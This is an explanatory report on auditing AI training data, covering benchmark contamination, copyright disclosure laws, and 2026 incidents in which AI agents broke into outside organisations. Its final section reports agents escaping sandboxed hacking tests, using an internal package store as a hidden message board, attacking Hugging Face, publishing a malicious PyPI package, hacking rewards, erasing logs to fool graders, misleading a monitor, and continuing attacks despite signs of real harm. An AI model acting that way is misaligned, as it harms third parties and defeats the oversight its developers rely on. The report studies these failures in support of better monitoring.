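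The figure for MBPP probably has more to do with the test than with the corpus. One of its exercises is to flatten a nested list, a common task that thousands of programmers have written code for independently of the test. The researchers also count a training example as a duplicate if it poses a more general version of the problem or supplies the key idea, a definition broad enough to include ordinary teaching material.

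The more important question is therefore whether such duplicates inflate scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this with MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as short stories, which had no natural duplicates in the Olmo 3 data they searched. They wrote four variations on each of 125 puzzles, mixed them into 9,500 ordinary examples, and trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the mixture. These models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on the 125 puzzles than models trained on ordinary examples alone, and 10 to 11 points higher on 125 other MuSR puzzles for which the researchers had written no variations.

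In the MATH experiment, by contrast, rewording a problem removed the benefit. Those models were tiny and couldn't solve competition problems at all, so they could rely only on the exact text. The MuSR models could already solve many of the puzzles, and each training puzzle came with a worked solution, so they could learn a method that also worked on similar puzzles.

A gain on puzzles the model has never seen looks more like learning than cheating, though the learning may be narrow. Olmo 3 did no better on a separate set of detective puzzles, but those were a poor test because it was close to random guessing on them from the start. Training on variations of logic-grid puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark barely helped or even lowered scores, while training on variations of MBPP exercises also improved results on a different programming test.

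The researchers call this amount of duplication natural because each puzzle had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for MBPP. But MBPP consists of beginners' Python exercises, and few kinds of question are as common in training data. Rewriting all 125 puzzles at once also meant that MuSR puzzles made up 5% of the training set. The experiment shows that paraphrases can inflate a score by ten points, but a typical benchmark may gain much less.

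### What outsiders can do without the corpus

The simplest defence is to write new questions. A model can't have trained on questions that didn't exist yet, and keeping them private delays their appearance in training data. But a new test is expensive to write, and a model may score lower on it than on the old one only because the questions are harder. Changing the wording or numbers of existing questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, is cheaper and keeps the difficulty roughly constant, so a large drop in score suggests that the model had memorised the originals.

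*CleanScore* (2026) describes an audit that compares a model's scores on published questions with its scores on fresh versions of them. The audit detects memorised wording but not a memorised solution, which is the opposite of the 13-word rule's weakness. When the researchers deliberately trained models on published questions, the audit detected it in one of the two model families tested. Training on the fresh versions did not widen the gap between the two scores, so a model that had learned from paraphrases would pass the audit.

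Another statistical test changes the order of the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Oren and colleagues as an example. A model trained on the benchmark's file should assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one. An auditor can compare the published order with 99 random ones. If the model wasn't trained on the file and the published order was arbitrary, that order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable. The auditor needs access to these probabilities, which some providers don't reveal. The test would also miss questions that reached the corpus one at a time from separate web pages.

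Benchmark authors can also put a marker string, a long sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably trained on a marked document. But people who copy a question to a forum or quiz site rarely copy the marker with it, so a model may have trained on the questions even if it can't complete the string.

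The most convincing outside evidence comes from getting a model to recite the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an investigation of a benchmark of 500 real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of the software.

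OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in conversations of up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini repeated details of a task's description and wrote out the fix when given little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. No model could reproduce a complete fix from the replacement, but OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken in other ways.

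### Answers looked up during the test

An agent that can browse the web may find the answer to a question online during the test, even if it never saw the question in training. Reviewers can check for this in the transcript, which records every page the agent opened, but not by searching the corpus or looking at the score.

*Glasseek* (2026) reproduces transcripts in which search agents opened web pages containing answers to test questions. One agent opened a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face and asked its page-reading tool for the reference answer, which was "Leeds". Another opened the published logs of an earlier evaluation and found a previous agent's answer. People who publish test logs so that others can check the results may therefore spoil the test for later agents, unless they restrict access.

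*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an analysis of 21,730 agent runs, also found many agents looking up answers on Hugging Face. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected similar cases from several organisations, including cybersecurity agents that found the solutions to hacking exercises in blogs. They accept that better test design would prevent some of this but argue that designers can't anticipate every shortcut.

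How often a research agent comes across test answers while searching the web depends heavily on the test. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks and had another model check whether the pages it read contained the answers. The agent came across the answer for about 24% of the questions on MedMCQA, an older test that exam-preparation sites have copied widely, but for under 3% on MedQA. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, opened pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions.

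The effect on the final score was smaller than one might expect from these rates, at most about 4%, because the agents would have answered many of the questions correctly without help. On MedMCQA, Tongyi was right 97.5% of the time when it had found the answer and 84.4% of the time when its searches had only turned up links to benchmark or exam sites. Evaluators can block known sites or cut off web access, but a test of web research requires that access, so someone has to read the transcripts.

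### What access to the corpus adds

If an evaluator only wants to know how good a model is, a new private test is better than searching the training corpus. The test directly measures performance on unseen questions, while a search leaves the evaluator to guess how much each match raised the model's score. Searching the corpus is more useful for repairing an existing test, because it shows which questions to discard and which training dataset contained them.

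Searching the training data can reveal leaks that outsiders would probably miss. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test among Olmo 3's reinforcement learning tasks. The Olmo team had filtered its data but missed these copies, and it reported scores on the benchmark. It has since fixed the error. Asking the model to recite the puzzles might not have exposed the leak, because a model can learn from such tasks without memorising their wording.

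A public web index is a poor substitute for the developer's own corpus. Xu and colleagues found only one of the 500 SWE-bench tasks in the January 2025 crawl and none in DCLM, yet the models that OpenAI questioned could reproduce fixes from the benchmark. The fixes are in public code repositories, which developers collect separately from web pages. A developer's assurance that it found no contamination therefore means little unless the developer also states which parts of the corpus it searched and what rule it used to identify matches. Searching by meaning is practical for at least the post-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight graphics processors.

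An outside evaluator could do all of this with query access to the corpus, without having a copy. A rival would learn little about where the developer gets its data from searches for a few thousand test questions. Searching would require the evaluator to show the developer its questions, so it should run the test first.

Developers that voluntarily open their training data risk embarrassment that developers with closed data avoid. Spiesberger and colleagues could find these problems only because Ai2 publishes its data, and they warn readers not to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. This disadvantage to open developers is a good argument for asking every developer whose test scores inform safety decisions to provide the same access.

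## What outsiders can learn about training data

Supporters of outside access argue that people who can search a training corpus will find problems its developer missed. Spiesberger and colleagues did this when they found copied test puzzles in Olmo 3's data, though the best-known example involves pictures.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B was a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, published it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse images.

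Possessing child abuse images is a crime, so Thiel could not check for them by looking. He used hashes, which are short codes computed from a picture that stay almost the same when the picture is resized. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. LAION had scored each picture for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel used those scores to choose which links to send to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with these lists. He then searched for more abuse images among pictures that resembled the matches.

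Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a significant undercount, because the lists contain only known images and many of the links had gone dead. Still, the suspected entries were only about one in 1.8 million, too few for random sampling to find reliably.

LAION took the dataset offline as the report came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after comparing the links with lists from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. Anyone with an old copy could compare the two versions and delete the same entries, but this did not change models already trained on them.

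LAION had the same data as Thiel and had tried to screen it, but Thiel checked it against hash lists, which LAION had not done. This is good evidence that outsiders can find what a developer misses, at least when they bring knowledge or tools that the developer did not use.

### Looking up a website or a book

Journalists have built simpler tools that let people check whether their own work is in a dataset. In April 2023 the Washington Post let readers look up websites in C4, a cleaned copy of a 2019 web crawl that Google and Meta used to train language models. C4 has 156 billion tokens, according to Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, which is small by current standards. Working with researchers at Ai2, the reporters ranked its 15 million sites by how much text came from each. A site that distributed pirated e-books ranked 190th, and two sites that published state voter registration records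 were in the top 100.

In September 2023 the Atlantic published a search tool for Books3, a collection of pirated e-books in a larger open dataset, the Pile. Authors could search for their names among the roughly 183,000 titles that the journalist Alex Reisner had identified. A second tool, published in 2025, covered Library Genesis, a pirate library with millions of books and papers. A match in the second tool means less, because it shows only that the book was in a library from which Meta had downloaded material, not that Meta trained a model on it.

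Authors and website owners mostly learned things from these tools that developers already knew or could easily have checked. Meta had named Books3 in its February 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model. A group of authors relied on that paper when they sued the company that July, two months before the Atlantic's search tool appeared. The tool helped other authors find out whether they might have a claim.

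Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, and the evidence it had to hand over showed that it had downloaded millions of pirated books. It settled for $1.5 billion. The lawyers had to tell authors who was eligible for payment, so the settlement produced a public, searchable list of about 480,000 titles. But the list covers books that Anthropic downloaded, which are not necessarily the books it trained on. The judge had treated downloading pirated copies as a separate matter from training, which he considered fair use.

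### Inspection under a court's supervision

In the United States, people who sue a developer can demand evidence from it, which has given a few outsiders access to training data that the public has never seen. In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company that their representatives could examine the data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The representatives had to sign confidentiality agreements and leave recording devices outside.

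The New York Times and the Daily News, which were also suing OpenAI, searched for their articles on two virtual machines OpenAI had set up. Their lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours on this when, on 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the saved search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but without the folder structure and original file names, so the publishers could not use it to work out where their articles had been used. The publishers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI said that a settings change the publishers had requested caused the problem, and that no files were lost.

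The terms of these inspections show that outsiders can examine a corpus without publishing it. But the method was slow and expensive because each side's experts had to build their own way of searching. The publishers argued that OpenAI was better placed to run the searches. With an index like infini-gram's, OpenAI could have counted the occurrences of any sentence in a fraction of a second.

When only the developer searches the training data, outsiders have to rely on its account of the results. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta told copyright plaintiffs that it had trained on only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years. At a hearing in September 2026, a federal judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me". Meta may have been right, but the plaintiffs had no independent way to check.

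Publishers without this kind of access may struggle to get a court to consider training at all. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. The case is the first on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court (*First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company*, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026). Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Partly for that reason, he considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. But he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles to answer users, since that use leaves traces in the answers. The court does not have to follow his advice.

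### Whether developers were punished for openness

Like Ai2, LAION attracted scrutiny by publishing its data, while companies that trained image generators on private collections avoided that scrutiny. Meta's openness about Books3 gave the writers who sued the company their evidence. In July 2023, the month of the lawsuit, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. A developer could reasonably conclude from these cases that publishing nothing was safer.

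*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and none of the 13 adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

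Part of the fall probably comes from changes in how the researchers measured it. They rewrote the questions for 2025 and began asking, for example, for the five largest sources of each kind of data. In 2024 they scored only companies that submitted a report, while in 2025 they also scored six companies themselves, using public information. But some companies did stop publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for instance, no longer discloses the computation and energy it used for training. Copyright lawsuits don't easily explain that change, since those figures wouldn't give authors a reason to sue.

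IBM is the main counterexample, with a score of 95, the highest in the index's history. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may care where a model's data came from. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish model weights but averaged only 30, so publishing weights doesn't guarantee openness about data. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and that market pressure is unlikely to improve disclosure on many of the weakest topics.

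The index can't show that lawsuits caused the decline, but the risk of being sued does give developers a reason to disclose less, especially when disclosure is voluntary. The EU and California both require some disclosure, which leaves the question of how much a reader can learn from it.

### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used at every stage of training, including post-training. The AI Office has had the power to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

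The European Commission's template requires more detail about websites than about anything else. A developer that crawled the web itself must list the top 10% of the domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If a large developer's crawl covered 15 million sites, as C4 did, the list would have 1.5 million domains. The owner of a fairly large website could check in seconds whether it was listed.

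In practice, developers have not published such lists. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found 39 public summaries just after enforcement began and thought another 20 were missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but the group found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the domains the company had scraped.

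OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has the same gap. Where the template asks for domain names, the company lists types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". For public datasets, it names Common Crawl but doesn't say which of the archive's many crawls it used. If it did, an outsider could at least check whether a page was in one of those crawls, although OpenAI might have filtered the page out before training.

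Some of this vagueness may come from the rule itself. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that developers could not tell whether to calculate the top 10% separately for each type of content, such as text or images, or for all types together. Under either reading, however, developers must list names, not just categories.

The template is much weaker on books. A developer must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type in the training set. For ten trillion tokens of public text, or about 38 terabytes, the threshold would be about 1.1 terabytes. Books3 is roughly a tenth of that threshold, so a developer that trained on it today could leave out its name and say only that it used other public datasets, some of which contained copyrighted material. A developer must name private collections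 only if they are already publicly known, and for books licensed directly from publishers, it has to state little more than that it has such agreements.

Enforcement is at an early stage. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that before it began, the leading developers had published no summaries, while some open-source developers had. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office could issue fines. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If the office insists on the domain lists, the summaries will become far more useful to website owners without any change in the law, though authors would gain very little.

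### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. Developers must address 12 topics on their websites, including the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information, and when they collected the data. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its model Grok on one of their drawings. A summary might give the illustrator a dataset name and collection period to check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

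OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs and doesn't name a single dataset, website or book. A reader learns that the data runs to trillions of tokens and may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's disclosures are also general. Its *Model training notice* lists "physical texts" among the material it may obtain from third parties, which is little help to an author who wants to know whether the company scanned their book.

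Even one company's disclosures can be hard to reconcile with each other. On its California page, OpenAI dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, but its EU summary gives the collection period for crawled data as March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had archived, but neither document explains it.

xAI's challenge has so far failed to stop the law. When District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against the company in March 2026, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than other speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. On appeal, xAI wants the court to apply a stricter test. At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

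California's defence is partly that the law requires little disclosure. According to Popular AI, the state's lawyers describe the summaries as high-level and say that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. This argument may be the best way to save the law, but a ruling that upheld the law on those grounds would make it harder for the state to demand more detail later. Summaries as general as OpenAI's could become the norm, and California would then in practice require less information about websites than the EU template does on paper.

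### Bills that would let copyright holders ask

Asking companies directly about their training data has not worked well. Researchers at two California universities used the state's privacy law to ask OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others for the personal data the companies held about them, including data used to train generative AI. None of the replies addressed the training data, according to NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The experts asked the state's privacy agency to confirm that the law already gives people a right to this information.

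Several bills would create such a right for copyright holders. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as introduced, an owner could ask a developer which of their works it had used. If the developer failed to respond as the bill required, the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that an OpenAI representative told state lawmakers in December 2025 not to require such disclosure and to focus on specific uses of AI, such as deepfakes. The bill had not become law by then. The legislature's two-year session has since ended, so the bill would have to be reintroduced if it did not pass.

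The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright holders subpoena a developer's training records if they swore to a good-faith belief that the developer had used their work. If the developer refused to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it could prove otherwise. Senators reintroduced the bill in July 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A House bill from 2024 would have made developers file a list of the copyrighted works used to train a model with the Copyright Office before releasing it.

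The table shows what each route would reveal to someone asking about one website or one book.

| Route | Status in December 2026 | A named website | A named book |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Enforceable since August | Should appear if the developer crawled it and it is in the top 10%, but developers have listed categories instead | Only if it is in a large public dataset that the developer names |
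| Request that the EU recommends developers answer | Voluntary | Yes, if the developer chooses to answer the copyright holder | Only if asked about a website that carried it |
| California AB 2013 | In force, appeal pending | Only if the developer names it as a source | Only if the developer names a dataset that contains it |
| California AB 412, as introduced | Not law at the end of 2025 | The owner could ask about copyrighted material on it | The owner could ask |
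| US TRAIN Act | Bill | The owner could subpoena records | The owner could subpoena records |
| US lawsuit | Available | Yes, under confidentiality | Yes, under confidentiality |

None of these laws or bills requires a developer to make its corpus searchable. The bills would come closest, because a developer that had to answer thousands of owners would need some way to search. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* notes that under existing EU law, owners still have to prove in a national court that a developer used their content and infringed their rights.

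### Answering questions without opening the corpus

A developer could answer narrow questions about its training data without letting anyone browse it. For example, the owner of a local news site could ask whether a model was trained on the site's articles. The owner could prove control of the site by placing a code on it, as website owners already do for search engines, and the developer could reply with the number of pages and tokens it used. To check for a book, the developer could search for several hundred passages from all parts of the text. If almost all of them matched, the corpus would almost certainly contain the book, but matches for only the famous lines could have come from reviews.

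Limiting site owners to searches about their own sites would answer most of the trade-secret objection. A rival could use an open search box to reconstruct a developer's list of sources, but it would learn very little by searching only for its own sites. Owners could still pool their results to build a partial list. However, the EU already expects large developers to publish the top 10% of the domains they crawl, which would reveal far more.

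Copyright complicates searches of training data in two ways. A tool that displayed matching passages could republish the works it was meant to protect, but reporting only the number of matches would avoid this. The harder problem is that confirming a work is in the data may help its copyright owner sue, which gives developers a motive to discard records that could be used against them. A right to ask whether a work was used would therefore achieve little unless developers also had a duty to keep the data and records of its sources.

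Takedowns can destroy such records too. A Danish anti-piracy group had Books3 removed from its main host in August 2023, and LAION withdrew its dataset that December. Both removals were justified, but they made it harder for researchers to check what earlier models had trained on. AIAL found that developers rarely explain what they do when somebody forces a public source offline. Developers would do better to stop distributing and training on the material but keep a list of its web addresses or hashes, so that they can still answer questions about it.

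Hazardous content is the best reason not to open every corpus to the public. A search engine for LAION-5B could have led people straight to abuse images. Text can also be dangerous. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues took the chemical names for their search of the Apertus data from a book with detailed instructions for making chemical weapons. The book was freely available online until it was recently removed from search results, and they thought excerpts had probably ended up in training data. A public index could make such text easy to find again.

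Restricted queries suit this material well. Thiel's search worked without anyone browsing the images, because PhotoDNA only checked whether a picture matched a known one. A child-protection organisation could run the same check on a private image collection inside the developer's systems, without either side having to publish anything. For weapons, a small group of vetted specialists could search for dangerous instructions and give the developer a list of documents to remove.

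A negative answer would still be less reliable than a positive one. Exact matching misses translations, and a developer that discarded web addresses while cleaning its data might be unable to say which sites it had used, even if it still had all the text.

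## What developers found by searching their own logs in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that AI agents they had been testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company noticed the break-ins as they happened. Both reconstructed the incidents days or months later from stored transcripts and other records, and would probably never have learned of several of them otherwise. But in the most serious case, OpenAI's staff had seen clear warnings weeks before the break-in and let the tests continue.

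### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, the model-hosting site Hugging Face announced that an intruder had reached its internal systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker had run code on its servers, collected credentials and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. It used AI agents to analyse the whole log and reconstructed the attack in hours, a task that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked text full of real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

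Hugging Face could tell from the log that the attacker was a system of autonomous AI agents, and it could identify the credentials they had touched, but not the model that powered them. A victim's log contains the commands that arrived, which may look much the same whichever company's model wrote them.

OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems, and investigators traced it to agents taking a hacking test. The agents had been storing files in somebody else's account on an outside service, and on 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done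 so because the attacker had used them. This was how OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face had also seen the outside account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers in its own records.

The identity of Hugging Face's attacker had been in OpenAI's transcripts for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning during the attack: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". A search of that week's transcripts for "HF" could have identified the attacker on the day of Hugging Face's announcement. The search would presumably also have returned many harmless runs, because researchers keep so many models and datasets on the site. OpenAI had also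 not yet connected the attack with its own tests.

The transcripts also showed why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company unrelated to their task, which Hugging Face could not have worked out from its own log. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of them already had the hidden answer by then, but had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the later stages of the attack could not have raised their scores.

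### The warnings that OpenAI's staff had already seen

The agents were not supposed to have internet access or to communicate with one another. They could install software packages through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran on its own servers. In May, during earlier training runs, agents discovered that they could leave files in the store for other agents to read, which turned it into a message board. They also found a way to make the store fetch things from the internet for them. OpenAI reconstructed the sequence afterwards:

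| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first note, asking other agents for a missing file | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and probed the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
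| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found signs of a break-in, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again, a day after the tests resumed, and rebuilt the message board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response until the alert of 19 July |

On 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, the staff who handled the alert had a largely correct explanation of it. They knew that agents were using the package store as a message board and as a route through the network. They had the evidence but judged it unimportant, so more storage would not have helped them.

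When the package store broke down on 4 July, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although a research team had seen it in late May and security staff had described it in June. They treated the problem as a compromised server, fixed the flaw that the agents had used, and restarted the tests. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Searching the company's own alerts for the package store's name might have been enough to connect them.

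Staff preserved the old store's files before rebuilding it. The rebuild cleared the message board from the live system, so without those files, investigators would later have had to recover the agents' notes from individual transcripts.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these hacking tests. OpenAI later checked the transcripts with its current monitors and concluded that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This result probably overstates how good the monitors are, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour.

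An alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody stopped the test after the June alert. OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity after its most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was accurate, so this rule would have required staff to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

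### Bad habits in old training transcripts

OpenAI then tried to find out where the agents had learned this behavior. It used AI monitors to review millions of transcripts from past training runs and tests, including models' attempts during reinforcement learning.

The review found that cheating became more common during the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it write files into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a test website that had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine and used that to change the time.

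OpenAI also counted how often agents communicated without permission. In one training run, the overall rate stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with agents working on other tasks, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the change. OpenAI thinks the habit began in legitimate exercises that required agents to work together, then spread to tasks where they were supposed to work alone.

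These trends make it plausible that training taught the model to attack anything that blocked it from reaching an answer, though only retraining without those rewards could confirm this. The trends are clearer than anything Anthropic found when it looked for the source of biased reasoning. They also suggest that how far back an investigation goes matters. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the models' behaviour independently, could not have found them in the period from 26 June to 13 July that METR (2026) says OpenAI set for the two groups.

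Some agents had erased or altered their outputs and message logs to keep the automated grader from noticing that they had cheated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. The agents described these plans quite openly in their written reasoning, which made the attempts easy to find. An agent that deceived the grader without writing down its intention would have been much harder to catch.

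### Anthropic's three searches

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began to review its own hacking tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It had received no alert or complaint before then. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs. By 24 July, the company had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest from April.

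The tests came from an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one incident, the fictional company Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack shared its name with a real website. The model broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

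Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that stored transcripts can reveal incidents that would otherwise stay hidden. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it and could have kept looking for the culprit, but the two organisations Anthropic reached had no reason to investigate, and Anthropic would have received no complaint. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but that did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

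But the transcripts had been available since April. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the tests as they ran, or by reading the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly afterwards. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted the search. Without it, Anthropic might have gone on storing the evidence without reading it.

The July search also missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic had used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. It noticed the gap in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task. The evidence was about seven months old when Anthropic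 found it, so a developer that deleted such logs after 30 days would no longer have had it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. They included many tests unrelated to hacking, tasks from reinforcement learning, and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%.
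2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful behaviour.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but a small one. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so about 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident.

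Each stage could miss incidents. If an agent damaged Anthropic's internal systems without mentioning a public address, the first scan would not pass on its transcript. The second-stage reviewer is an AI model that might accept the agent's excuses. Anthropic saw this happen when it tested new monitors that read the reasoning in stored transcripts. They caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly claimed it was in a simulation and the monitor concluded that nobody was being harmed. The large search did flag the Mythos 5 case, but it is a poor sign for log review that the transcript in which the model reasoned worst was also the one that misled the monitor.

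Anthropic had itself taken Claude's reasoning too much at face value. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, on the grounds that Claude believed it was in a simulation. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the stored transcripts, sometimes editing the evidence the models saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they restarted the research model that had stopped on its own, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

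For these experiments, the researchers needed each model and the full text in its context at a given step, so a short incident summary would not have been enough. The experiments also changed what Anthropic had to fix. If Claude had only been misled about its surroundings, sealing the test environment properly would have solved most of the problem, but a model that continues despite strong evidence of real harm also needs better training.

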